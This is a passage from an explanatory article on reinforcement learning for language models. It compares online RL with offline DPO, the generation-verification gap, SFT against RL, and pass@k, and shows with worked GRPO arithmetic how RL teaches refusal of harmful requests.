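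With GPT-4o as the judge, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher across datasets of different sizes. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, even though the reward model had been trained on the same comparisons as that policy.

The online version was a restricted form of RL because it drew all its samples in one batch at the start, whereas PPO and GRPO keep sampling from the updated model. *Humanline* (2025) reports broad agreement that online methods achieve better peak performance, and that DPO with fresh samples closes much, but not all, of the gap with PPO. The advantage may depend on model size. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge computer code, GRPO beat offline DPO by 23 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 7 points with a 14-billion-parameter one.

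### What could explain the gap?

Perhaps feedback is more useful on answers that the model is likely to give. Swamy and colleagues reply that this doesn't identify a mechanism, since one could in principle calculate the best policy from the reward model without sampling. In practice, there are too many possible answers to do that. Their summaries could run to 53 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{249}$ sequences of that length. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that the data processing inequality is misleading in such cases because it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. For a limited learner, computation can create usable information, much as mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from known axioms.

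If redundant samples make it easier to find a good policy, more of them should help further. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the data for online training, but the win rate hardly changed. This counts against the idea, though the first batch may already have provided most of the benefit.

A second explanation is that DPO does too little to keep the policy close to the reference model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) argues that offline methods suffer from a kind of exposure bias, since they train on the reference model's answers, and that their penalty becomes ineffective once the policy has moved far from that model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. But both versions in their experiment had the same penalty, and in earlier work, adding an explicit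 KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data. To test whether this explains the gain, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset from a single SFT model's samples, which GPT-4o judged. Online training still improved the policy that offline DPO had produced.

Finally, reward models might handle unfamiliar answers better than policies do. They did, but they also predicted preferences better on new comparisons of the familiar kind. So their advantage on unfamiliar answers still needs explaining, and in particular why a network would learn a reward more easily than a policy from the same data.

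### Simple judges, complicated writers

Swamy and colleagues attribute the improvement to the generation-verification gap, the extent to which judging an answer is easier than producing one. Checking a completed Sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits, but solving it takes much more work. Likewise, judging a summary requires checking that it covers the main points and contains no errors, while writing one requires choosing each word so that a good summary is still possible.

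*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference mathematically. The ideal probability of the next token depends on the rewards of all the answers that could follow it, weighted by how likely the reference model is to write them. A policy trained directly on comparisons has to learn this combination of rewards and reference-model probabilities, while a reward model only has to learn the rewards of complete answers.

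The reward model and the policy may be equally large networks, but neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. On Swamy and colleagues' account, the first stage of RLHF therefore finds a fairly simple reward function that fits the comparisons, and RL then finds the best policy for that function. The two stages search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct training searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons by accident. The researchers proved that if the RL step loses nothing, its result is the same as direct training restricted to the smaller set. The reward model therefore helps by narrowing the search, even though it adds no information beyond the comparisons.

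Shi and colleagues worked out how many fewer comparisons a reward model can need than DPO in a simplified task with two-token answers. Suppose the reward could depend on $d$ features of an answer but only $k$ of them matter. With $n$ comparisons, a suitable reward model's error shrinks roughly as $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error cannot shrink faster than about $d/n$. If 50 out of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are about 345 and 1,000, so DPO would need about three times as many comparisons, leaving aside constant factors. DPO needs more because most of the structure that makes the reward easy to learn disappears when a policy has to express the reward token by token.

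### Attempts to break the explanation

If this account is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging an answer is no easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues looked for such cases.

They first checked that judging summaries is easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

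The researchers then made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, which take little planning. The advantage of online training shrank to about one percentage point at most, as the account predicts. But the low sampling temperature could also explain this result, because many of the 25 two-word summaries of a post may have been identical, leaving the reward model little to choose from.

Next they made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A judge would need to know that reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training didn't improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy still had room to improve. The result fits the account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that online training fails whenever the reward model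 can't learn to score answers accurately.

A last experiment varied the amount of data. With unlimited comparisons, direct training could find the right policy and the gap should vanish, but the gap stayed roughly constant up to the full dataset of about 93,000 comparisons. Swamy and colleagues conclude that summarisation would need far more data. That may be true, but it also means that the experiment could not have refuted their explanation.

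A more serious challenge concerns the finding that separate reward models predict preferences better than the rewards implicit in a policy. Swamy and colleagues attributed this to the policy's harder task of learning to write answers as well as judge them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a policy can learn to judge answers without learning to write them, because the implicit reward depends on how much training has changed an answer's probability. If the probability of a correct answer rises from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion while that of wrong answers stays the same, the policy ranks the correct answer first but will still almost never write it.

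An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once, confirmed this. These routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, a policy with a billion parameters told them apart in 99.3% of new cases, slightly more often than a separate reward model did, but it could not produce a single correct route.

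Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how much each kind of reward model depends on an answer's wording. A separate reward model scores an answer using the network's internal summary of the whole text, which reflects its meaning, while implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens. The researchers trained both kinds on a few phrases of agreement and disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right. After training on general chat, however, separate reward models were better on new chat answers (75% against 65%) but worse on mathematics and code (62% against 72%).

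Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO. But their result removes one piece of Swamy and colleagues' evidence for that explanation and suggests another possible cause, which is that DPO's dependence on wording makes its policies worse.

The explanation also depends on the reward model being able to represent what people want. Shi and colleagues tested this by finetuning GPT-2 Large with another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF beat DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. DPO did better when they left the policy unfrozen and froze most of the reward model instead.

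### Where judging is no easier

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made the generation-verification gap measurable. They take a model's answers, reweight them by a judge's scores, and see how much the average quality improves:

$$\text{gap}=J(\pi_w)-J(\pi),\qquad \pi_w(y\mid x)\propto \pi(y\mid x)\,w\big(s(x,y)\big)$$

$J$ is the true average quality, $s$ is the judge's score, and $w$ is a function that turns scores into weights. With $w(s)=e^{s/\beta}$, this is the reweighting formula again. In the example with three answers, the judge was perfect and the gap was 0.71. If the judge gave every answer the same score, the gap would be zero. If it confused good answers with bad ones, the same formula would lower the mean reward from −0.2 to −0.78.

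Song and colleagues mostly had models judge their own answers and kept only those that passed. On trivia questions, this filtering raised accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model they tested, even one that answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know who won a match can't tell whether its guess is right.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) shows that whether a model can recognise a right answer it can't recall depends on how often it has seen the fact in training. The researchers taught models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. Every model learned to recognise the right answer before it could recall it. The gap usually closed with more training, but it reopened when the models later learned unrelated facts, because recall faded faster than recognition. However, the researchers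 supplied the wrong answers in these tests. A model's own wrong guesses are probably harder for it to reject, because they are the ones it rates as plausible.

A task that is easy to check in theory can also be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues gave models four-by-four Sudokus. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, a Chinese open model, solved 9% of them, and selecting the answers it judged correct raised this by 17 points. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing. The smallest models also could not improve on grade-school mathematics by judging their own answers.

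In general, the gap grew when the judge was stronger and shrank when the writer was stronger, since a strong writer's mistakes are harder to spot. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found something similar in RL. A policy with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a judge with 32 billion. But with a judge of its own size, the policy did no better when the researchers trained the judge than when they left it untrained.

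Creative writing has no answer key, but judging it seems easier than producing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models on creative writing, using comparisons between answers as the reward. The trained model beat its base model 55% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75% at 14 billion.

A model quickly learns nearly all it can from judging its own answers. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of training, whatever the model's size. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes from earlier work that rewards based on a model's own confidence generally can't do better than rewards based on whether the answer is correct.

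### Feedback that adds information

The puzzle about information applies to a fixed set of comparisons, but developers can collect new ones. Meta did so every week for *Llama 2*, using answers from its latest models. Each batch gave the reward model people's judgments of answers the policy had learned to give since the earlier data was collected.

Automatic checks score every answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes the principle as checking the final answer and ignoring the steps that led to it. Suppose a dataset contains a mathematics problem and its solution, 42, but no working. SFT can only teach the model to say "42". With RL, the model tries many lines of reasoning, and the check rewards those that end in 42. That one solution is enough to score any number of attempts, including those that use methods nobody has written down.

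Information theory can put a figure on this feedback. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the result of one check carries on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds one time in ten, and nothing when it always succeeds or always fails, which is also when GRPO learns nothing.

The result of running a program follows from the program itself, so a learner with unlimited computing power would not need to run it, but real models do. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level without any human games to imitate. It started with only the rules and a simple learning algorithm, and improved by playing against itself and seeing who won.

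Few tasks have rules like these. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* sets three conditions for a good check: it must be accurate, take much less work than producing an answer, and stay accurate when a model trains to satisfy it. According to the paper, only formal domains such as proof checking, program execution and games have checks that meet all three. Human raters, reward models and language models acting as judges all become inaccurate if a model is trained hard enough to satisfy them.

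## How much does reinforcement learning add, and does it teach anything new?

RL outdid imitation before developers applied it to language models. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. It then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the resulting policy won more than 80% of its games against the supervised policy it started from. But the full program, which examines many candidate moves before choosing one, played better with the supervised policy's suggestions. The researchers guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. The same trade-off is central to the current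 dispute about language models.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RL model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The RL summaries were longer, which accounts for some of the preference. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. That comparison measures the combined effect of SFT and RL, since GPT-3 had neither. But in the same study, people also rated the SFT models above GPT-3 and the RL models above the SFT models.

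*DeepSeek-R1* reports that RL alone raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. With long RL training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 47.0%. It reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead used SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model gained more from these examples than from its own RL, although they came from a larger model that RL had already improved.

### SFT and RL with the same feedback

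Comparing an RL model with its starting point doesn't show whether SFT could have done as well with the same information. Marsili and Gkioxari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, used the same judge for both methods. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about images by writing a plan and a short program that calls vision tools, for example to locate objects or estimate their distance. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assessed whether the plan was logical and the program followed it. For the SFT version, they finetuned Qwen3-8B on programs that had scored at least 0.7 out of 1 during RL training.

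RL scored 44.0% on a test of three-dimensional reasoning, compared with 38.3% for SFT. RL also scored higher on a robotics benchmark (69.5% against 64.5%) and on counting objects (75.9% against 74.5%). The untrained model, which used a weaker object detector, scored 37.5% on the three-dimensional reasoning test, so SFT on approved programs hardly helped there. However, that test has only 100 questions, so the difference between RL and SFT is about six questions.

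RL can also beat imitation of a much stronger model. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow detailed instructions, such as a request for exactly three bullet points without the word "travel". DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, a 20-billion-parameter model checked each answer against it, and the reward was the share of items the answer satisfied. For comparison, the researchers finetuned Command R7B on answers written by a 120-billion-parameter model.

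| | Before training | SFT on the 120B model's answers | RL with the 20B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 73.9% | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 87.6% | 83.6% | 89.6% |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 35.7% | 31.8% | 39.3% |

Neither method trained on mathematics, but SFT lowered the mathematics scores and RL raised them. The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because RL also used DeepSeek-R1's checklists. RL's results also depended on the judge, and RL did not improve instruction following when the untrained model was the judge.

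In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) used the same example answers for SFT and RL. In the RL version, the model wrote eight answers, and each earned a reward based on how similar its meaning was to the example's, as measured by a separate network. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to open-ended requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 21.0% of comparisons after SFT, 26.3% after RL and 30.7% after SFT followed by RL. But with another dataset, the same model solved 65.2% of programming problems after SFT and 56.7% or 62.8% after RL, depending on which network measured the similarity.

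RL seems to have its clearest advantage when conditions change after training. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) taught a Llama model a game in which the player combines the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. RL raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". Accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with SFT.

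The paper's title overstates the finding. The rule never changed in the SFT examples, so the model could learn them without using the rule, and more varied examples might have prevented this. RL also needed a supervised stage first, because the original model's output was too disorderly for RL to work. In the card game, RL added only 3.5 points, and most of the difference between RL and SFT came from SFT making the model worse.

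Which method works better also depends on how hard the problem is for the model. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt 1,000 mathematics problems eight times each. They trained one copy of the model with RL and another with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to other problems. RL did better on problems the original model had solved in at least three of its eight attempts, while SFT did better on problems the original had never solved. SFT also made the model fail some problems it had previously solved.

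The researchers therefore combined SFT and RL. Their method runs RL, collects the problems on which every attempt fails, and periodically finetunes the model on a stronger model's solutions to those problems. It averaged 52.6% over six benchmarks, higher than SFT alone, RL alone or SFT followed by RL. SFT alone took by far the least compute, at 64 processor hours compared with 320 for RL and 416 for the combination, not counting the compute needed to produce the solutions.

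### When the examples are perfect

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) reports the smallest measured benefit of RL. In each task, the model being tested is given a faulty setup for training an AI model, with excerpts from the training logs, and must identify the fault, calculate some quantities and correct the settings. A program generates the tasks and grades the answers, with partial credit. The researchers finetuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,200 tasks with correct answers, then ran 60 steps of GRPO.

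SFT raised the average score on hard problems from 30.9 to 82.8 out of 100. RL after SFT added 0.22 points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) on the types of problem where the researchers expected it to help most, and 0.33 points (0.02 to 0.68) on problems with unfamiliar wording and variations. RL without SFT gained only 1.6 points on the hard problems and 3.0 on the unfamiliar ones.

The model still had 17 points to gain on the hard problems after SFT, so the tasks had not become too easy. Sagtani and Garg suggest that its remaining errors were too consistent for GRPO to learn from. GRPO learns from differences in score between attempts at the same task, but on 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the model had not mastered, three attempts all earned the same score.

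Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about RL in general. First, the examples were perfect, because the program that generated the tasks also supplied the answers. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether RL corrects for careless examples, and few real tasks come with 1,200 flawless answers. Second, the RL stage was very short. It lasted 60 steps of 16 problems each, with attempts made in groups of eight, whereas DeepSeek's first run lasted 10,400 steps with twice as many problems in each. Sagtani and Garg acknowledge both limits, and that they tested one small model, one algorithm and one random seed. Their result still supports comparing an RL model with the SFT model it started from, rather than with the original model. On the unfamiliar problems, the RL model scored 51.8 points higher than the original model, but SFT had supplied 51.5 of those points.

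### One attempt or many

All these scores measure how often a model succeeds, on average, in a single attempt. They can't distinguish a model that has learned to solve new problems from one that has become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. For this, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single problem with success rate $p$ per attempt, this is the formula from best-of-n sampling again:

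$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model can solve 80% of the problems in a test, each with a 0.2 chance per attempt, and can never solve the rest. After RL, it solves 60% of the problems every time and never solves the other 40%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 60% |
| 4 | 47% | 60% |
| 7 | 63% | 60% |
| 32 | 80% | 60% |

The RL model is far better when each model gets one attempt per problem, but the base model solves more of the problems when each gets seven or more. The extra attempts are useful only if someone can check the answers. A programmer can run 32 candidate programs through a set of tests and keep one that passes, but a person with 32 different answers to a medical question still has to work out which one is right.

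Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that real models behave much like this example. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL version at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

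The base model's rare successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. The base model had solved 25 grade-school problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The same was true for five of six AIME problems. The pattern was also the same in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

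Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes good answers more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning. In support, they found that the base model gave the RL model's answers a high probability, but tested this on only two problems. Six RL algorithms produced similar results. Unlike RL, which has to work with what the model samples, distillation supplies solutions from outside, and a 7-billion-parameter model finetuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base model at every $k$.

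The central measurement has held up. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Here RL nearly doubled single-attempt accuracy, and the base model needed 256 attempts to catch up. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model solved after RL but had got wrong before it when always choosing the most likely token. When the original model sampled its answers instead, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Its average success rate on them was 23.5% per attempt, so the problems were already within its reach before RL.

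Some of the improvement at one attempt comes from formatting rather than reasoning. The same paper found that short RL training mostly taught the model to format its answers as the test required. Longer training, over 2,000 further steps, raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the scoring ignored format.

### Can reinforcement learning reach problems the base model never solves?

Pass@256 can fall even as a model learns to solve new problems, because the score reflects only the balance of gains and losses. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Early in training, the model began to solve a fair number of problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Later, it stopped solving a larger number that it had previously been able to solve.

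The formula for pass@k explains why ordinary RL does so little for this score. RL typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, so the estimated pass@256 is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is 1 to 14 decimal places. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. Most training goes to such problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

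When Chen and colleagues instead trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. GRPO would provide no training signal on such problems, because it subtracts the group's average reward and every answer has the same reward. Here, each wrong answer kept its reward of −1, so training made the sampled mistakes less likely and left more probability for answers that the model had not tried.

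The base model may still be able to solve a problem it failed in 256 attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is one in 500, it will fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time. Some of the apparently new successes may therefore have been rare ones that became more common. The researchers' final method, which concentrates training on rarely solved problems, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the final method's pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's. These results are better evidence that RL can preserve the range of problems a model can solve than that it can widen it.

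Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The range of solvable problems widened most where the starting model was weak. On much of the mathematics, where it was already strong, the range stayed the same or shrank. This fits the results of Yue and colleagues, who tested mainly mathematics and programming, which make up a large part of pretraining data. But the starting model had itself been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment doesn't show what RL would add to a model fresh from pretraining.

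*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that RL has no correct answers to reinforce on problems the model can't solve. Another approach is therefore to make those problems temporarily easier. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a teacher guides the model through them, with a curriculum that works backwards from the end of the solution. Training on 128 such problems matched or beat ordinary GRPO on 2,000 problems, and AIME scores rose at every $k$ up to 256. The teacher supplies information that the model lacked, as in distillation, so this doesn't show that RL discovers such solutions unaided.

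### A few choices in each answer

If RL only made the base model's likely answers likelier, it should be possible to get the same benefit without training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescales. On MATH-500, a set of easier problems, power sampling improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement. The test is imperfect because real samplers only approximate the intended distribution, and 22% of the power-sampled answers on AIME never reached a conclusion. Still, the results suggest that RL does more than make the base model's likely answers likelier.

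To find out where the improvement comes from, the researchers generated answers with both models together. At each position, they compared the two models' most likely tokens. If the tokens matched, the base model continued the text. If they differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, they used the RL model's token. On AIME, these combined answers were right 18.4% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the RL model.

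The RL model tends to begin its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The RL model also writes "Wait" about six times per answer, often before checking a step. When the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Pausing to check helps at some points and disrupts at others, and RL had apparently taught the model something about when to do it. But most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, so these pauses are only part of the explanation.

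With 256 attempts, the combined answers solved 67.5% of the problems, and the RL model solved 61.4%. The choices that make RL more accurate therefore don't have to reduce the range of problems a model can solve. The method runs both models at every token, so it is more useful for studying RL than for answering questions. It also can't show that RL created reasoning the base model could never have produced.

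### New abilities from old ones

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the distinction between sharpening old abilities and creating new ones is less clear in long problems, where errors compound from step to step. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL raises the rate per step to 95%, the model will succeed about once in 13. RL would then have made a practically impossible problem solvable by improving steps the model could already do.

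RL might also teach a model to combine skills it had only used separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that transform strings of letters and taught a model each one. They then ran RL on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve these problems, as well as ones that chained together more functions than any problem in its RL training. SFT on the same combined problems did not have this effect. Because the functions were invented, the model could not have practised combining them in pretraining.

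Results on more natural problems are partly consistent with this. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. After RL on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after RL on single problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 58.5% to 78.4%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, in which the player must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and found expressions with structures absent from training. They learned balanced expressions such as $(a+b)\times(c+d)$ before deeply nested ones such as $a-(b\times(c+d))$, and remained unreliable on some nested forms.

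Practising skills separately is usually not enough for a model to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often reached more than 69% accuracy on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a different strategy from the one they had practised, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

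Studies disagree on whether SFT must first show the model how to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five algebra problems worked well if the supervised data had included chains of two. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The paper acknowledges that this contradicts Yuan and colleagues. The difference may be due to how hard the first RL problems were. Yuan and colleagues began RL with combinations of two functions, which a model can occasionally get right by accident. A model that has never chained anything may never complete a chain of three to five, and so never earn a reward.

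Weaker evidence from inside the network suggests that RL can teach something new. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked internal patterns of activity associated with reasoning and found 13 that were not statistically detectable early in RL but were by the end. It interprets them as reasoning behaviour built from scratch. But these patterns could have existed in the base model without being active on the problems tested, just as a model may be capable of a solution that doesn't appear in 256 attempts.

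Models trained with a great deal of RL have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They can't have copied these proofs from their training examples, so they can do more than reproduce known solutions. But we can't tell how much of this ability came from RL, because the models also had better pretraining, further supervised training and far more computation for each problem. To measure RL's contribution, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems and tools, and at least as many attempts.

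## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to refuse harmful requests?

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to refuse the same way it teaches mathematics, except that the prompt is a harmful request and the judge gives a high reward for declining it.

### One training step on a harmful prompt

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's email account. The training program samples eight answers, of which seven explain how to do it and one declines. The judge gives the refusal a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the GRPO advantages are

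$$A_{\text{refusal}}=\frac{1-0.125}{0.3307}\approx +2.65,\qquad A_{\text{harmful}}=\frac{0-0.125}{0.3307}\approx -0.38$$

The update makes the refusal more likely and the seven harmful answers less likely. As the model refuses more often, the push on each refusal shrinks and the push on each harmful answer grows. Once seven of the eight answers are refusals, each refusal has an advantage of only +0.38, while the remaining harmful answer has −2.65. If all eight answers are refusals, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the prompt. The same happens if none of them is a refusal, even though the model has not yet learned to refuse that prompt.

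Rewards used in practice are finer-grained than 1 and 0. For example, OpenAI's later safe-completions method rewards the most useful safe answer rather than a flat refusal.

### Why supervised finetuning comes first

The model learns only from groups of answers that contain both refusals and harmful answers. If it refuses a request with probability $p$, a group of eight answers contains both with probability $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$.

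| Refusal rate | Groups of eight with both kinds of answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

At a refusal rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight answers contain no refusal and are wasted. If the developer first finetunes the model on some example refusals, until it refuses perhaps 10% of the time, 57% of groups will contain a refusal when RL starts. This takes much less compute than reaching 57% by sampling alone, which would require about 840 answers per prompt.

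The problem isn't peculiar to GRPO or to small groups. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result about the gradient, the change in the parameters that would raise the expected reward fastest. For a prompt $x$,

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\big\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

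Here $V$ is the expected reward, $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters. $\mathrm{STD}$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. If nearly all of those answers earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is low. The researchers proved that PPO has the same problem.

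RL teaches refusal slowly when a model rarely refuses, as a model with a single adjustable number $z$ shows. Let its probability of refusing be $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. With a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is $p$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.09 when the model refuses 10% of the time and 0.001 when it refuses 0.1% of the time, about ninety times less. SFT on an example refusal minimises $-\log p$, whose derivative has size $1-p$, or 0.9 and 0.999 in the same two cases, so its gradient stays large when refusals are rare. GRPO partly compensates for RL's small gradient by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, but this doesn't help when a group contains no refusal.

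The KL penalty allows a large shift toward refusal. With $\beta=0.04$, as in *DeepSeekMath*, a reward advantage of 1 for refusing multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, in the objective's exact solution. But training can only reinforce refusals that the model samples.

Razin and colleagues looked for this problem in seven text-generation datasets, using two small pretrained models. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards that barely varied, often because the model continued the text instead of doing the task. RL changed the rewards on those prompts much less than on others, while SFT affected prompts more evenly. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding a bonus for varied answers did not fix the problem adequately, but a short supervised stage did. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the prompts let RL reach 96% of the reward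 it reached after SFT on all of them.

None of these datasets tested refusals. But the researchers expect vanishing gradients when developers try to reverse something a model already does, and teaching a model that answers everything to decline some requests is such a reversal.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) started from Alpaca-7B, a supervised model, partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompts. After the first of three rounds of training, the model handled most of the harmful prompts safely, so it could learn little more from them. The researchers then had people attack the model (red-teaming) and added the prompts that still got harmful answers to the training data.

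### What example refusals leave out

SFT has to supply the first refusals, but a developer who continues with it instead of moving to RL gives the model only examples of what it should write, not of what it would otherwise have written.

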